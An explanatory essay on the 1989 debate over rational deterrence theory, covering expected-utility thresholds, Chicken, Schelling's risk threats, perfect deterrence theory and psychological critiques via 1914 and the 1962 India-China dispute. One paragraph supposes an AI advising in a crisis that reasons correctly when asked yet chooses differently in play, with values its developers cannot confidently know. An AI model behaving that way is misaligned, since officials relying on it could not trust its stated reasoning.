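# The Rational Deterrence Debate and Its Psychological Critics

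## What deterrence is and what was disputed in 1989

Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep another party from doing something it might otherwise do. In the study of war, where the term is mainly used, it means one state's attempt to stop another from attacking by convincing it that an attack would bring more harm than gain. The United States based much of its Cold War security policy on deterrence, first to protect allies in Western Europe and the Far East from the Soviet Union and China, and later, once nuclear missiles could reach American cities, also to protect itself. Rational deterrence theory, which scholars developed to explain when such threats work, holds that a state attacks only if it expects more from attacking than from leaving things as they are. In January 1989 the journal *World Politics* published a symposium of five articles in which defenders and critics of the theory,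 some of the critics drawing on psychology, argued over whether the historical record supports it.

### The basic terms

Suppose a state holds a border valley that its neighbour claims. The state announces that it will fight if the neighbour sends in troops. The neighbour is the challenger (or "initiator" in much of the literature), the actor that considers attacking or otherwise changing the status quo by force. The state that holds the valley is the defender, the actor that threatens a response to prevent the challenge.

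According to the political scientists Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, a deterrent threat works when the challenger's expected utility is lower from attacking than from the status quo. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The calculation depends on the challenger's own estimates, including the costs of war, the chance of winning it and the chance that the defender will actually fight.

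Some invented numbers make this concrete. Give the status quo a value of 0 and an unopposed seizure of the valley a value of 10. A war would cost the challenger 35, and it puts its chance of winning at one half, so war is worth (0.5 × 10) − 35 = −30. If *p* is the probability that the defender fights, attacking is worth

$$10(1-p) - 30p = 10 - 40p.$$

This falls below 0 once *p* exceeds one quarter. If war is bad enough, the defender therefore needs to convince its neighbour only that there is a modest chance of it.

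The probability *p* is the threat's credibility, meaning how likely the challenger thinks the defender is to carry it out. Resolve is how much loss or risk an actor will accept rather than give way. Credibility can differ from the defender's actual resolve because the challenger may misjudge that resolve. A defender that fully intends to fight may fail to deter a challenger that doubts it, and a bluffing defender may succeed.

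Threats also differ in when they apply and whom they protect. The political scientist Patrick Morgan, in *Deterrence: A Conceptual Analysis* (1977), distinguished general from immediate deterrence. General deterrence is a standing threat that keeps a rival from starting a crisis, such as a garrison that has been in the valley for twenty years. Immediate deterrence is a threat made after a challenge has begun, to stop it from becoming an attack, as when the neighbour has massed troops at the border and the defender warns it not to cross. Direct deterrence protects the defender's own territory, while extended deterrence protects a third party, as the American commitment to West Germany did. Both direct and extended threats can be general or immediate.

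Coercive diplomacy is closely related to deterrence, but it uses threats to make an opponent stop or undo something it has already done. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, explains why this may be harder than deterrence. People tend to give losses more weight than equal gains and to take larger risks to avoid them. Handing back a valley already taken feels like a loss, whereas never taking it only means forgoing a gain. For the same reason, a challenger that lost the valley ten years ago may be harder to deter, because it may still regard the valley as its own.

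### From deductive theory to case studies

The founding texts of deterrence theory came from the first two decades of the nuclear age. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* traces the classical literature to Bernard Brodie, who saw shortly after Hiroshima and Nagasaki that preventing war would become the main purpose of the American security apparatus. William Kaufmann's essay *The Requirements of Deterrence* followed in the mid-1950s, and Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* and *Arms and Influence* in 1960 and 1966. These writers worked mostly by deduction, often with the help of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their central puzzle was credibility, or why anyone would believe a nuclear threat when carrying it out might ruin the state that made it. Much of the literature deals with ways to make such commitments believable, for instance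 by making it difficult to back down. Schelling drew examples from many centuries but, as Achen and Snidal acknowledge, did not attempt to study particular cases intensively.

Other scholars then studied historical cases. Alexander George and Richard Smoke published *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* in 1974. According to Levy, the book grew out of George's frustration with deterrence theory, which he found too abstract, too little informed by history and of little use to policy makers. George and Smoke asked the same set of questions about each of a series of crises, a method George called structured, focused comparison. One of their general propositions was that challengers, with very few exceptions, act only when they believe they can calculate and control the risks. A defender that makes its commitment clear can therefore still be challenged if the challenger finds a way around the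 commitment that looks safe.

Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) examined how leaders read and misread one another's intentions. By 1979 there was enough of this work for Jervis, in *Deterrence Theory Revisited*, to describe it as a third wave of deterrence theory, after Brodie's generation and the game-theoretic writing that followed. He called deterrence theory the most important American theory of international relations, but said it lacked clear limits on where it applies, any account of how to change an adversary's motives, and any treatment of rewards.

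The findings that most provoked the 1989 dispute were published over the next few years. In *Between Peace and War* (1981), Richard Ned Lebow examined brinkmanship crises, in which a challenger defies another state's commitment, expecting that state to back down. Defenders in these crises had usually defined their commitments clearly, announced them repeatedly and shown the means and the will to fight. The challengers went ahead anyway, mostly without good evidence that the defender was weak or irresolute, and most ended up retreating or at war. Jervis, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein extended the argument in *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), with studies of the five occasions between 1969 and 1973 when Egyptian leaders seriously considered using force against Israel, Israel's side of that conflict, and the origins of the 1982 Falklands War. If these accounts are right, leaders sometimes attack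 despite threats that, by the theory's own standards, should have stopped them.

### The symposium of January 1989

Achen and Snidal opened the symposium by defending the theory. They valued case studies as a source of ideas but argued that the critics' generalisations did not amount to a rival theory, and that the critics chose cases in too biased a way to test the existing one. George and Smoke (1989), in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, replied that a deductive theory without observable measures cannot predict how any single crisis will end, and that it omits much of what a policy maker needs, including the use of positive inducements. Jervis, in *Rational Deterrence*, took a middle position, arguing that many of the case findings contradict the strategic writing of the 1950s and 1960s but fit some other rational theory, while many more are incompatible with rationality. Lebow and Stein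 (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, were the harshest critics. They argued that deterrence theories assume a challenger who seeks gains, takes risks and faces no domestic pressure, and that such challengers rarely appear in the historical record. They described these as theories about "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments". Downs (1989), in *The Rational Deterrence Debate*, closed the exchange by arguing that the camps needed each other, because the formal theory would not describe the world until it dealt with systematic errors of judgment, and the psychologists needed something like formal methods to work out the strategic consequences of those errors.

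The symposium did not settle the matter, and in 1990 the same journal carried a second exchange, between Lebow and Stein and the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, who had tested deterrence statistically. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and security scholars, later described the view that deterrence does not work as the predominant one in the literature. Formal theorists did not accept that view. Quackenbush (2010), in *Deterrence theory*, argued that the classical version had logical faults and that a repaired version, in which a threat is credible only if the defender would prefer to carry it out, gave the best basis for further work. On the psychological side, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025), in *Shooting From the Hip*, drew on an experiment under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles and the texts of American Cold War elites. They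 report evidence that support for deterrence comes from gut feeling, and that careful analysis inclines people toward diplomacy and cooperation. This challenges an assumption both camps had largely shared, that deterrence is a strategy of calm calculation.

### Three questions that ran together

Jervis complained that the issues in this debate were often confused with each other. At least three questions should be kept separate, because answering one does not answer the others: whether leaders reason well, whether the theory predicts what they do, and whether threats are good policy.

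Judging whether leaders reason well means examining how they think and deliberate, such as whether they look for evidence against their plans and take warnings seriously. Achen and Snidal admit that they disagree with each other about whether decision makers often make anything like expected-utility calculations, but they do not think the theory depends on it. A leader who never weighs probabilities but reliably leaves dangerous neighbours alone behaves just as the theory predicts.

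The reverse also happens. In the valley example, the challenger's government might expect to fall unless it recovers the territory, which would make the status quo worth −20 to it instead of 0. If it puts the chance that the defender will fight at 70 percent, attacking is worth 10 − 28 = −18. That is better than −20, so the government attacks. Nobody has made an error of reasoning, but an observer who assumed that challengers go to war only for gain would have predicted peace. Lebow and Stein say there are real cases of this general kind, in which leaders calculate as they do in the theories but don't act as the theories predict.

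The bare condition that Achen and Snidal state has not failed here, since it allows any values, but it does not explain where the −20 came from. Jervis argues more generally that an actor's values and beliefs enter a rational theory from outside, and that only empirical research can supply them. Someone who fills them in after the war has begun can make almost any decision look rational. Much of the 1989 argument comes down to a disagreement over which assumptions about challengers belong to the theory and which are optional.

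Whether threats are good policy is another separate question. In the original valley example, the status quo is worth 0 to the challenger and the threat's credibility is one half, so attacking is worth −10 and the challenger does not attack. Suppose the defender then reinforces its garrison as a precaution, which raises its credibility to 70 percent. The challenger's public takes the new troops as a sign that the valley is lost for good, the government's hold on power weakens, and the value of the status quo drops to −20. The challenger attacks, so the more credible threat has brought on the war it was meant to prevent. Expected-utility reasoning can describe this outcome, so a person can accept the theory and oppose the threat. A person can also believe that leaders reason badly and still favour threats, because a muddled leader can be frightened off.

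These questions ran together partly for political reasons. Deterrence was central to American foreign policy, and Jervis observed that political preferences drove many arguments that looked historical or scientific. Whether Nikita Khrushchev acted rationally when he put Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 was a historical question, but the answer also mattered for how the United States should treat the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

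All three questions now arise for AI systems that negotiate, issue or receive threats, or advise officials in a crisis. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of bluffs, wounded pride and wishful war plans. A model could reproduce those patterns without their original causes, even though it has no office to lose in a coup and so may escape the pressures that Lebow and Stein blame for bad decisions. A model might also calculate expected utility correctly when asked and then choose differently as a player in a simulated crisis, so sound reasoning would not settle how it behaves. As for policy, a threat deters only by putting at risk something that its target values, which for a human government usually means territory, lives or power. What an artificial agent values depends on what training has led it to pursue, which its developers may not know with much confidence.

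## The case for rational deterrence theory

The disputed valley calculation is an example of a general condition, and the case for rational deterrence theory rests mostly on how much that condition implies.

### The condition for deterrence

Let *S* be the value the challenger places on the status quo, *G* the value of getting what it wants without a fight, and *W* the value of a war, which already includes its chance of winning and the costs it expects to bear. Let *p* be the probability that the defender resists. The challenger refrains from attack if

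$$(1-p)G + pW < S.$$

The left side is the expected utility of attacking, and every quantity is the challenger's own estimate. As long as *G* is larger than *W*, the condition amounts to

$$p > \frac{G-S}{G-W}.$$

Suppose the status quo is worth 0, an unresisted gain 100 and a war −100. The threshold is then 100/200, so the challenger attacks only if it puts the probability of resistance below 0.5. At 0.4, attacking is worth 60 − 40 = 20. At 0.6 it is worth −20. Changing one value at a time moves the threshold:

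| Situation | *S* | *G* | *W* | Resistance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0 | 100 | −100 | above 0.5 |
| Much costlier war | 0 | 100 | −900 | above 0.1 |
| Bigger prize | 0 | 300 | −100 | above 0.75 |
| Worse status quo | −50 | 100 | −100 | above 0.75 |
| Better status quo | 50 | 100 | −100 | above 0.25 |
| War the challenger expects to profit from | 0 | 100 | 20 | no probability is enough |

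The last row concerns capability. A threat is capable if the challenger would rather keep the status quo than suffer what the defender threatens. A challenger that prefers war to the status quo will not be deterred, even if it is certain the defender will resist. Capability therefore depends on more than weapons, because a challenger that finds the status quo bad enough may prefer a war it expects to lose.

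Credibility and the harm from war can substitute for each other, as the second row shows. In a passage Quackenbush quotes in *Deterrence theory*, Kenneth Waltz similarly argued that the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation deters, whereas a state facing only conventional weapons can sensibly attack if it thinks it will probably succeed.

Higher stakes raise the threshold. The effect is probably larger than the table shows, since a bigger prize usually makes winning a war more valuable too. The fifth row shows that a defender can also deter by making the status quo more attractive, without strengthening its threat, which critics of deterrence might welcome.

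### What Achen and Snidal meant by a theory

Analysts can use these results without knowing exact utilities, because the condition gives the direction in which each change should push a challenger, whether the disputed territory is small or large. Achen and Snidal valued this generality. They attributed the theory's power to its logical cohesion and its few simple first principles, and called that power "conceptual, not mathematical", in a passage that Amadae (2015) quotes at the head of a chapter on nuclear strategy in *Prisoners of Reason*.

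By this standard, even an accurate list of findings from past crises is not a theory. Achen and Snidal reject the idea that theory emerges from masses of facts and lower-level generalisations. They draw a comparison with physics, where Galileo's law of falling bodies is a generalisation and Newton's theory explains why it holds. They argue that rational choice theory belongs in the same category as Newton's theory.

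George and Smoke had proposed that deterrence is more likely to succeed when the challenger believes that the defender has suitable forces, is motivated enough to use them, and will not be stopped by domestic politics. Achen and Snidal doubted that such propositions challenged the rational model or even added to it. In the terms used above, suitable forces lower *W*, while motivation and political freedom raise *p*, so the inequality already implies what George and Smoke had inferred from their case studies.

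The theory's defenders also pointed to its influence on American policy, from the basing of bombers in the 1950s to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme of the 1980s. This is weak evidence that the theory is true. Jervis also noticed that if the theory changed how officials behaved, it could not have explained their behaviour before they learned it.

Achen and Snidal conceded in a footnote that the theory was unfinished. The probability of retaliation should be derived from a game in which the challenger is unsure of the defender's preferences, and theorists were still struggling to produce a satisfactory version of that game. They also reported a remark by the political scientist Harrison Wagner that "the rational theory of deterrence" does not exist. They answered that people could believe Newton's laws without fully understanding gravitation, and that the main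 conclusions of a proper deterrence theory could likewise be foreseen before the supporting arguments were complete. In their reply, George and Smoke called this answer a "confident assurance". The comparison with Newton makes deterrence theory look better supported than it was, since astronomers could check his laws against the motions of planets without knowing what gravity was, and nobody had a comparable record of successful predictions about crises.

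Achen and Snidal's final claim was that rational deterrence, whatever its gaps, was "the only intellectually powerful alternative available". A psychological critic could show that leaders misjudge risks, but that finding alone would not establish whether a defender should reinforce or withdraw its garrison. The inequality at least identifies what the answer depends on.

### Acting as if one had calculated

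Much of the psychological evidence shows leaders failing to gather information, compare options or weigh the odds. Quackenbush replies in *Deterrence theory* that this evidence concerns procedural rationality, or how someone reaches a decision. The theory assumes only instrumental rationality, meaning that an actor offered two options chooses the one that leads to the outcome it prefers.

Achen and Snidal likewise argue that the theory requires behaviour that obeys the axioms of rational choice, which are mostly requirements of consistency. For example, a government that prefers peace to war and war to surrender must also prefer peace to surrender. Its members need not calculate anything, as long as they act as if they had. The economist Milton Friedman made this style of argument famous in the 1950s. The standard example is a tennis player, who returns a serve without solving the equations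 for the ball's flight. Someone who did solve them could still predict fairly well where the player will run.

This defence also gives less weight to what leaders say about their own thinking. Achen and Snidal regard such statements as noisy data, which researchers should discount more heavily than common sense suggests. If a test based on reported preferences fails, either the theory or the reports may be wrong. To show how weak such evidence can be, they wrote a hypothetical reconstruction of President Kennedy's reasoning and warned readers not to count it as evidence for the theory. Their objection is stronger against a case study that relies on one memoir than against one in which minutes, diaries and orders from the time all agree.

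Jervis did not think the athlete analogy helped. Leaders face far more complex situations than athletes, have far fewer chances to practice, and seldom get clear feedback. A professional tennis player has returned many thousands of serves and seen within a second or two whether each return was good. A president may face one or two serious nuclear crises in a career, and if the opponent holds back, the president may never learn whether the threat worked or the opponent had no intention of attacking. Practice under these conditions is unlikely to produce the skill that the "as if" argument depends on.

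Competition, rather than practice, might make actors behave as if they were rational. Davis (2022), in *Better than a bet*, finds Friedman's original argument narrower than the popular version, in which economists may always assume rationality. Friedman held that in a highly competitive market, firms that fail to act as if they were maximising profit go bankrupt, so the survivors look rational whatever their managers think. Waltz applied the argument to states, expecting those that neglected their security to fail.

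Davis accepts that this has happened at times. Between about 1450 and 1550, improved artillery made castle walls much easier to breach, and the number of small independent states in Europe fell sharply. But most deaths of states come in clusters, so the pressure is strong in some periods and weak in others. Jervis had similarly noted that useful traits do not automatically appear and that useless ones can persist where selection pressure is weak. Davis expects choices to come closest to the rational model where survival is precarious, where relevant information is easy to get and leaders share beliefs about cause and effect, and where a state's institutions correct the biases of individuals. In a nuclear crisis, survival is precarious, but relevant information is often hard to get because each side hides what the other most needs to know. The "as if" defence therefore gives a reason to expect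 roughly rational behaviour in some settings, but in others the theory must still be tested against evidence about how leaders behave.

### Fitting the utilities afterwards

Lebow and Stein objected that the theory is too easy to defend against contrary evidence. They cited a review by Paul Schoemaker, who argued that if analysts may add new factors after a decision to show that it was optimal, that claim becomes practically impossible to refute. They also quoted the political scientist Dwain Mefford, who found "virtually no limit" on the ways an analyst can assign utilities, probabilities and outcomes to a real political situation.

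For any values of *G*, *W* and *p* in the inequality, attack is the better choice if *S* is low enough, and restraint is better if *S* is high enough. An analyst who is free to choose *S* after the event can therefore explain any war or peace.

Theorists have the same freedom with beliefs. Lebow and Stein cite Egypt's minister of war, Shams al-Din Badran, who estimated in May 1967 that Egyptian forces could handle the American Sixth Fleet if it intervened on Israel's side. They ask whether Achen and Snidal would class this as a pathology outside the theory's scope or as a systematic miscalculation that counts against the theory. A theorist could also enter the minister's estimate as a high value of *W* and declare an Egyptian challenge rational.

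Quackenbush accepts much of this, though he does not see it as a concession. Proving that an action was rational or irrational would require knowing the actor's private preferences and view of the situation. He thinks this is immensely difficult, if not impossible, so theorists assume rationality instead of testing it. In his view, emotions and cognitive limits may shape what an actor wants without making the actor irrational. This use of the word is coherent, but it means that rationality alone rules out almost nothing, so any predictions must come from additional assumptions about what particular actors want and believe.

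Those assumptions must be based on evidence other than the decision they are meant to explain. Achen and Snidal's distrust of self-reports makes this harder for their own side, because it rules out one of the obvious sources. The remaining evidence is mostly indirect, such as a state's alliances, trade, geography and earlier conduct. The charge of unfalsifiability applies to many after-the-fact accounts of why a given leader attacked or held back, but researchers can avoid it by choosing such measures in advance and then testing the predictions.

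The bare condition is hard to refute because it is so unspecific, and Lebow and Stein believe history contradicts the more specific versions. A defender of the theory can answer them by finding assumptions that are both specific and accurate. Whether anyone has done so is an empirical question that "as if" reasoning cannot settle.

### Why a ruinous threat may not be believed

So far we have assumed that the challenger already has a value for *p*. In a real dispute the challenger has to estimate it, and the natural way is to ask what the defender would gain by fighting.

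This creates a problem inside the theory. Suppose both sides have nuclear weapons, and the defender would rather lose the valley than fight a nuclear war. Once the challenger crosses the border, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would only add the defender's own destruction to the loss of the valley. As Amadae describes the paradox, nuclear deterrence depends on promising an action that would serve no purpose when the time came. A rational defender concedes. The challenger can foresee this, so it puts *p* at 0 and attacks. Bigger bombs do not help, because although they make war worse for the challenger, they also give the defender more reason to avoid it.

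Zagare and Kilgour's *Perfect Deterrence* (2000) traces the problem to Chicken, the game that most early strategists had in mind, formally or informally. Two drivers speed toward each other, and the first to swerve loses face. In international politics, each state can cooperate by accepting the status quo or defect by trying to overturn it. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's ranking first.

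| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | Status quo (3, 3) | B wins (2, 4) |
| **A defects** | A wins (4, 2) | Conflict (1, 1) |

Early strategists modeled nuclear peace with a game in which peace is not a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing only its own choice. In the status quo, either state could improve its outcome from 3 to 4 by defecting while the other cooperates. Conflict is not an equilibrium either. The only equilibria in which both players make definite choices are the two cells in which one state wins and the other gives way.

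Zagare argues in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that deterrence theorists could explain the long superpower peace only by assuming that states are rational when an opponent deters them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction. Two years before the symposium, Achen had similarly observed that rational deterrence theory must assume nations are not always rational in their own interest. The theory's critics, however, mostly accused it of assuming too much rationality.

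One proposed way out was commitment. If a driver visibly tears off the steering wheel, the other driver's best choice is to swerve. Daniel Ellsberg's 1959 notion of critical risk explains why. A player's critical risk is the highest probability of the opponent defecting at which the player is still willing to defect. Zagare and Kilgour illustrate this by treating the ranks in the table as utilities. If State A sees a 40 percent chance that B will defect, cooperating is worth 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.6 and defecting is worth 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.8, so A defects. Above 50 percent, A does better to cooperate. A player that commits to defection tries to push the opponent's estimate past that point.

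Governments can rarely bind themselves to fight the way a driver in a game of chicken can by throwing away the steering wheel. If the defender only announces that it will fight, and the challenger believes it, the status quo is a Nash equilibrium. But the defender's plan still commits it to fighting if challenged, a choice it would regret. Game theorists therefore use a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which an announcement alone does not meet. This standard requires every planned choice to be rational, including choices at points the players never expect to reach.

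### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling answered that a defender can threaten to raise the risk of a war neither side wants, rather than threaten to go to war deliberately. It could, for example, put forces on alert or move troops into the other side's path.

A numerical example shows why this might work. Suppose nuclear war is worth −10,000 to each side, the valley is worth 100 to the challenger, and losing it is worth −200 to the defender. No rational defender would choose war over a loss of 200. But suppose it can start a standoff that carries a 1.5 percent chance of accidental war for each day the challenger stays in the valley. Each day lowers the challenger's expected utility by about 150, which is more than the valley is worth to it, so it has reason to leave at once. The defender accepts an expected loss of at most about 150 to avoid a loss of 200, so starting the standoff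 is rational. A challenger that foresees this does not enter the valley.

The result depends on the defender having more at stake. If the stakes were reversed, the challenger could outlast the defender, which is why Schelling described such crises as competitions in risk taking. Robert Powell later showed formally that such threats can deter in a perfect equilibrium, so the defender never has to plan an irrational choice.

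Quackenbush is not persuaded by Schelling's mechanism, which requires that war can begin without anyone deciding on it. The usual example is the First World War, but the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined the crisis of July 1914 and found very little basis for the claim that events ran out of control. Quackenbush reasons that if even that war came from deliberate decisions, the threat of an accidental one is not credible.

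This objection goes too far. It removes the favourite example, but it does not show that two nuclear forces on high alert carry no risk of accident, and the tactic only requires leaders to believe there is some risk. A better objection is that the mechanism depends on something outside the players' choices. Schelling explains how a rational state can gamble on disaster, but the disaster itself has to come from a malfunction, a panicked officer or an order that goes astray.

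### Perfect deterrence theory

The problem arises because both sides in Chicken always rank conflict last. Zagare and Kilgour changed that assumption. In their perfect deterrence theory, some defenders would rather fight than concede, and only these defenders have credible threats. The theory is called "perfect" because it requires every choice in the model to be rational, even at points the players never reach.

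In the simplest version of the theory, the challenger either attacks or leaves things alone, and if it attacks, the defender either fights or concedes. A defender that prefers conflict to concession will fight, so a challenger that prefers the status quo to conflict will not attack. The status quo is then the only rational outcome, and it does not depend on bluffs or accidents.

The challenger usually cannot observe the defender's preferences, so its estimate of *p* becomes its estimate of the chance that the defender would rather fight. In the starting case of the first table, a challenger that puts this chance at 60 percent refrains. This largely explains where the probability of resistance comes from, an explanation Achen and Snidal had admitted was missing.

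Some of the results are less intuitive. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare adds a third move: after the defender resists, the challenger can hold firm or back down. If conflict is the worst outcome for both, the challenger would back down at the last step, so the defender can safely resist. The challenger foresees a humiliating retreat and makes no demand. Deterrence succeeds even though the defender would never have chosen war. If only the challenger's preference changes, so that it would rather fight than retreat, it will hold firm. The defender would therefore concede, so the challenger makes its demand. Since the defender is the same in both cases, deterrence fails in the second because the challenger is unwilling to be seen backing down.

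It follows that a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence, while a capable threat is necessary but not sufficient. Making war more destructive strengthens deterrence only up to a point, and it can make threats on behalf of an ally harder to sustain. Zagare therefore favours forces large enough to hurt an attacker but no larger, and bargaining that rewards cooperation and answers defiance in kind. Many classical theorists had drawn the opposite conclusion about force size, which casts doubt on Achen and Snidal's claim that the main results were foreseeable before anyone had solved the game.

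The theory has had some success in tests. Paul Senese and Quackenbush reasoned that imposed settlements should last longer than negotiated ones, because a settlement imposed by a victor leaves only one side wanting change, while a negotiated one may leave both dissatisfied. They found strong support in 2,536 settlements of interstate conflicts between 1816 and 1992, even after allowing for relative power and how decisively the conflict had ended. Quackenbush also built measures of states' utilities to test the theory's predicted outcomes directly, which is the kind of work needed to answer the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. The results generally supported the predictions.

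However, when preferences are hidden, the models often have several equilibria, and even the conditions most favourable to peace are consistent with war. Zagare takes this as a sign that deterrence is fragile. Multiple equilibria also make the theory harder to refute, because either outcome can be consistent with it.

Perfect deterrence theory also does not fully remove the nuclear paradox. It shows that deterrence is consistent with rationality if some defenders prefer war to concession, but that preference is much harder to believe in when war would destroy the defender's own cities than when it would be a conventional war over a valley. Zagare's account of the Cuban missile crisis partly avoids this difficulty because the threat he considers decisive was limited. Khrushchev came to believe that the United States would remove the missiles by force if it had to. If the only available threat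 is national suicide, a rational challenger still has to wonder whether anyone would carry it out.

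## The critics' case: leaders attack from need and deceive themselves

Formal theorists asked whether a rational defender would carry out its threat, but Lebow and Stein were more interested in the challenger. They held that leaders sometimes attack even when the threat against them is believable and the war looks likely to go badly. In their view, deterrence theorists had missed this because of what they assumed about challengers.

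### Four assumptions about challengers

Lebow and Stein regard deterrence theories as attempts to specify what challengers want and believe, which the bare condition does not do. They identify four assumptions the theories generally share: challengers are instrumentally rational, take risks to pursue the largest gain, face no domestic constraints, and know whether they are the challenger or the defender.

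The critics object to instrumental rationality because, they argue, leaders depart from rational calculation in ways a deductive theory cannot accommodate. Quackenbush replies that the theory concerns choices, not the thinking behind them, but this only partly meets the objection. Faulty thinking can also change the choice, because a leader who wrongly concludes that the defender will back down may attack when a leader with accurate beliefs would hold back.

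A risk-prone actor prefers a gamble to a sure outcome of the same average value. Lebow and Stein found few challengers who gambled this way for gain. They read Khrushchev in 1962, Japan's leaders in 1941 and Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1973 as trying mainly to avoid losses. Lebow considered Hitler an exception.

Scholars of war had written little about domestic politics. In *Domestic Politics and War*, Levy names Lebow as an important exception, for arguing that political elites often defy deterrent threats because of their own interests at home. A president, for example, may lose office by keeping a peace that is good for the country.

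The remaining assumption fails when both sides think they are defending themselves. Before 1914, Russia planned to enlarge its standing army by 40 percent by 1917 and used French money to build railways toward its western border. Russian planners wanted protection against a quick German victory, but German generals expected an attack on two fronts and planned to strike first. A government that does not believe it is the aggressor is unlikely to take a deterrent threat as a warning against aggression.

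Of the four assumptions the critics attack, the inequality that Achen and Snidal defended requires only instrumental rationality. The other three objections therefore apply to the theory as strategists have used it, but not to the inequality itself. Lebow and Stein would answer that most of the theory's predictions come from the extra assumptions, so theorists who drop them have to replace them.

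### Need and opportunity

The critics proposed an account of motive. An opportunity-driven challenge is an attack prompted by the prospect of gain against a weak or irresolute defender. A need-driven challenge is prompted by fear of the consequences of inaction, at home or abroad. A state that invades a disputed valley after the garrison goes home for the winter is probably acting on opportunity, while a government that invades because it expects to lose power without the valley is acting from need.

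Many real cases mix the two. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 partly because Iran was in disarray after its revolution, and partly out of fear that Ayatollah Khomeini would export that revolution to Iraq. The distinction still matters, because the two accounts predict different behaviour:

| | Defender looks weak | Defender looks strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger under little pressure** | Opportunity account: attack. Need account: restraint. | Both: restraint |
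| **Challenger under acute pressure** | Both: attack | Opportunity account: restraint. Need account: attack is likely. |

Lebow holds that leaders with no pressing troubles usually leave a weak neighbour alone. Zagare, a rational deterrence theorist, agrees in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that states generally do not attack just because they have an opportunity. But Lebow himself classes India's invasion of Pakistan in 1971 and Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982 as driven by opportunity.

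The other disagreement, which has drawn most of the argument, concerns cases in which a desperate challenger faces a strong defender. Most of the brinkmanship crises in Lebow's *Between Peace and War* are of this kind, since they began without good evidence that the defender was weak or irresolute. The challengers faced foreign or domestic dangers, or both, and believed that only a successful challenge could overcome them in time. Lebow did not claim that they were right, and his explanation requires only that they believed it.

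In 1987 the political scientist John Orme re-examined these failures and disputed Lebow's reading, arguing that the challengers generally had reason to doubt the defender's capability or resolve. If so, deterrence failed because defenders practised it badly, and the cases are weak evidence against the theory.

The crisis of July 1914, one of Lebow's cases, partly supports Orme. Germany, believing that the war would stay in the Balkans, encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia. Britain had no treaty obliging it to fight for France. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July, and the British foreign secretary did not plainly warn Berlin until the 29th. That night the German chancellor urged Vienna to show restraint, so the British threat seems to have had some effect once it was clear. But Russia and France had a formal alliance, and German leaders had gambled on Russia staying out despite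 many signs that it would not.

Lebow answered that disinterested third parties should judge whether a commitment was credible. If researchers treat every challenge as proof that the threat was not credible, then properly practised deterrence can never fail by definition, and the claim that it works is empty. He also granted that historians will always disagree about individual crises, so he said he relied on a set of ten failures, from the Fashoda crisis of 1898 to the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.

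He was right about the circularity. But a challenger decides using its own estimate of the probability, so an outsider's estimate cannot show that the calculation should have come out against attack. It can reveal a mistake if the challenger had the same evidence and drew a much more optimistic conclusion. Using ten cases also helps less than it might, because hindsight can distort all of them in the same direction. For example, a defender that went on to fight looks more resolute to a historian than it did at the time.

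Even if Orme was right that the evidence was often ambiguous, the challengers tended to read it as supporting the plan they already wanted to follow. The critics use psychology to try to explain why.

### From a painful choice to a false belief

Psychologists distinguish unmotivated bias in such judgments, which comes from ordinary shortcuts in processing information, from motivated bias, which serves a wish or protects the person from distress. Lebow and Stein relied mainly on motivated bias and took their account of it from *Decision Making* (1977) by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. India's 1962 border conflict with China shows how motivated bias can work.

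India and China disputed territory at both ends of their Himalayan frontier. In the west, China had built a road across the Aksai Chin plateau, which India claimed. In the east, India held land up to the McMahon Line, a boundary that China did not recognise. From late 1961, under what became known as the forward policy, India set up small military posts in the disputed western territory, some of them behind Chinese positions. Lebow therefore treats India as the challenger and China, which warned India to stop, as the defender, although Indian leaders thought they were defending their own territory.

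The process that Janis and Mann describe starts when a person sees serious risks in every option. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru could accept Chinese control in the west, but parliament and the press, already angry about border clashes in 1959, would have called that surrender. His alternative was to try to push back an army that was stronger and better supplied than his own.

Someone in this position feels stress and looks for a safer way out, and can search carefully as long as there seems to be hope of finding one. China had offered India something close to a safe way out in April 1960, when the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, came to New Delhi for talks. China would give up its claims in the east if India made concessions in the west. *The Reputational Imperative*, a study of Nehru's territorial disputes, points out that for much of this period Indian officials doubted the legal strength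 of their western claim and thought the east far more valuable. Nehru still turned down the exchange.

According to Janis and Mann, people who lose hope of a good solution often turn to defensive avoidance. They cope with a painful choice by ignoring or explaining away warnings about the chosen course. They may put the decision off or shift responsibility to someone else. If they can do neither, they may resort to bolstering, which means settling on the least objectionable option and then exaggerating its benefits, playing down its drawbacks or treating its dangers as remote. Bolstering lets people act with some confidence after a hard choice, but if it starts before the decision, it also cuts short the search for alternatives.

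The forward policy was well suited to bolstering. As long as China did not attack the posts, the government could show the public that it was acting, apparently without risking a war. India's intelligence chief had forecast that China would not use force against the posts even where it could.

Once leaders have committed themselves to a policy, they ignore warnings. In July 1962 Chinese troops surrounded an Indian post in the Galwan valley but did not attack it, and officials in Delhi took this as proof that the policy worked. The encirclement could as easily have been a last warning. In August the general in charge of the western sector wrote that his scattered posts could not withstand a Chinese assault, but the government did not withdraw them.

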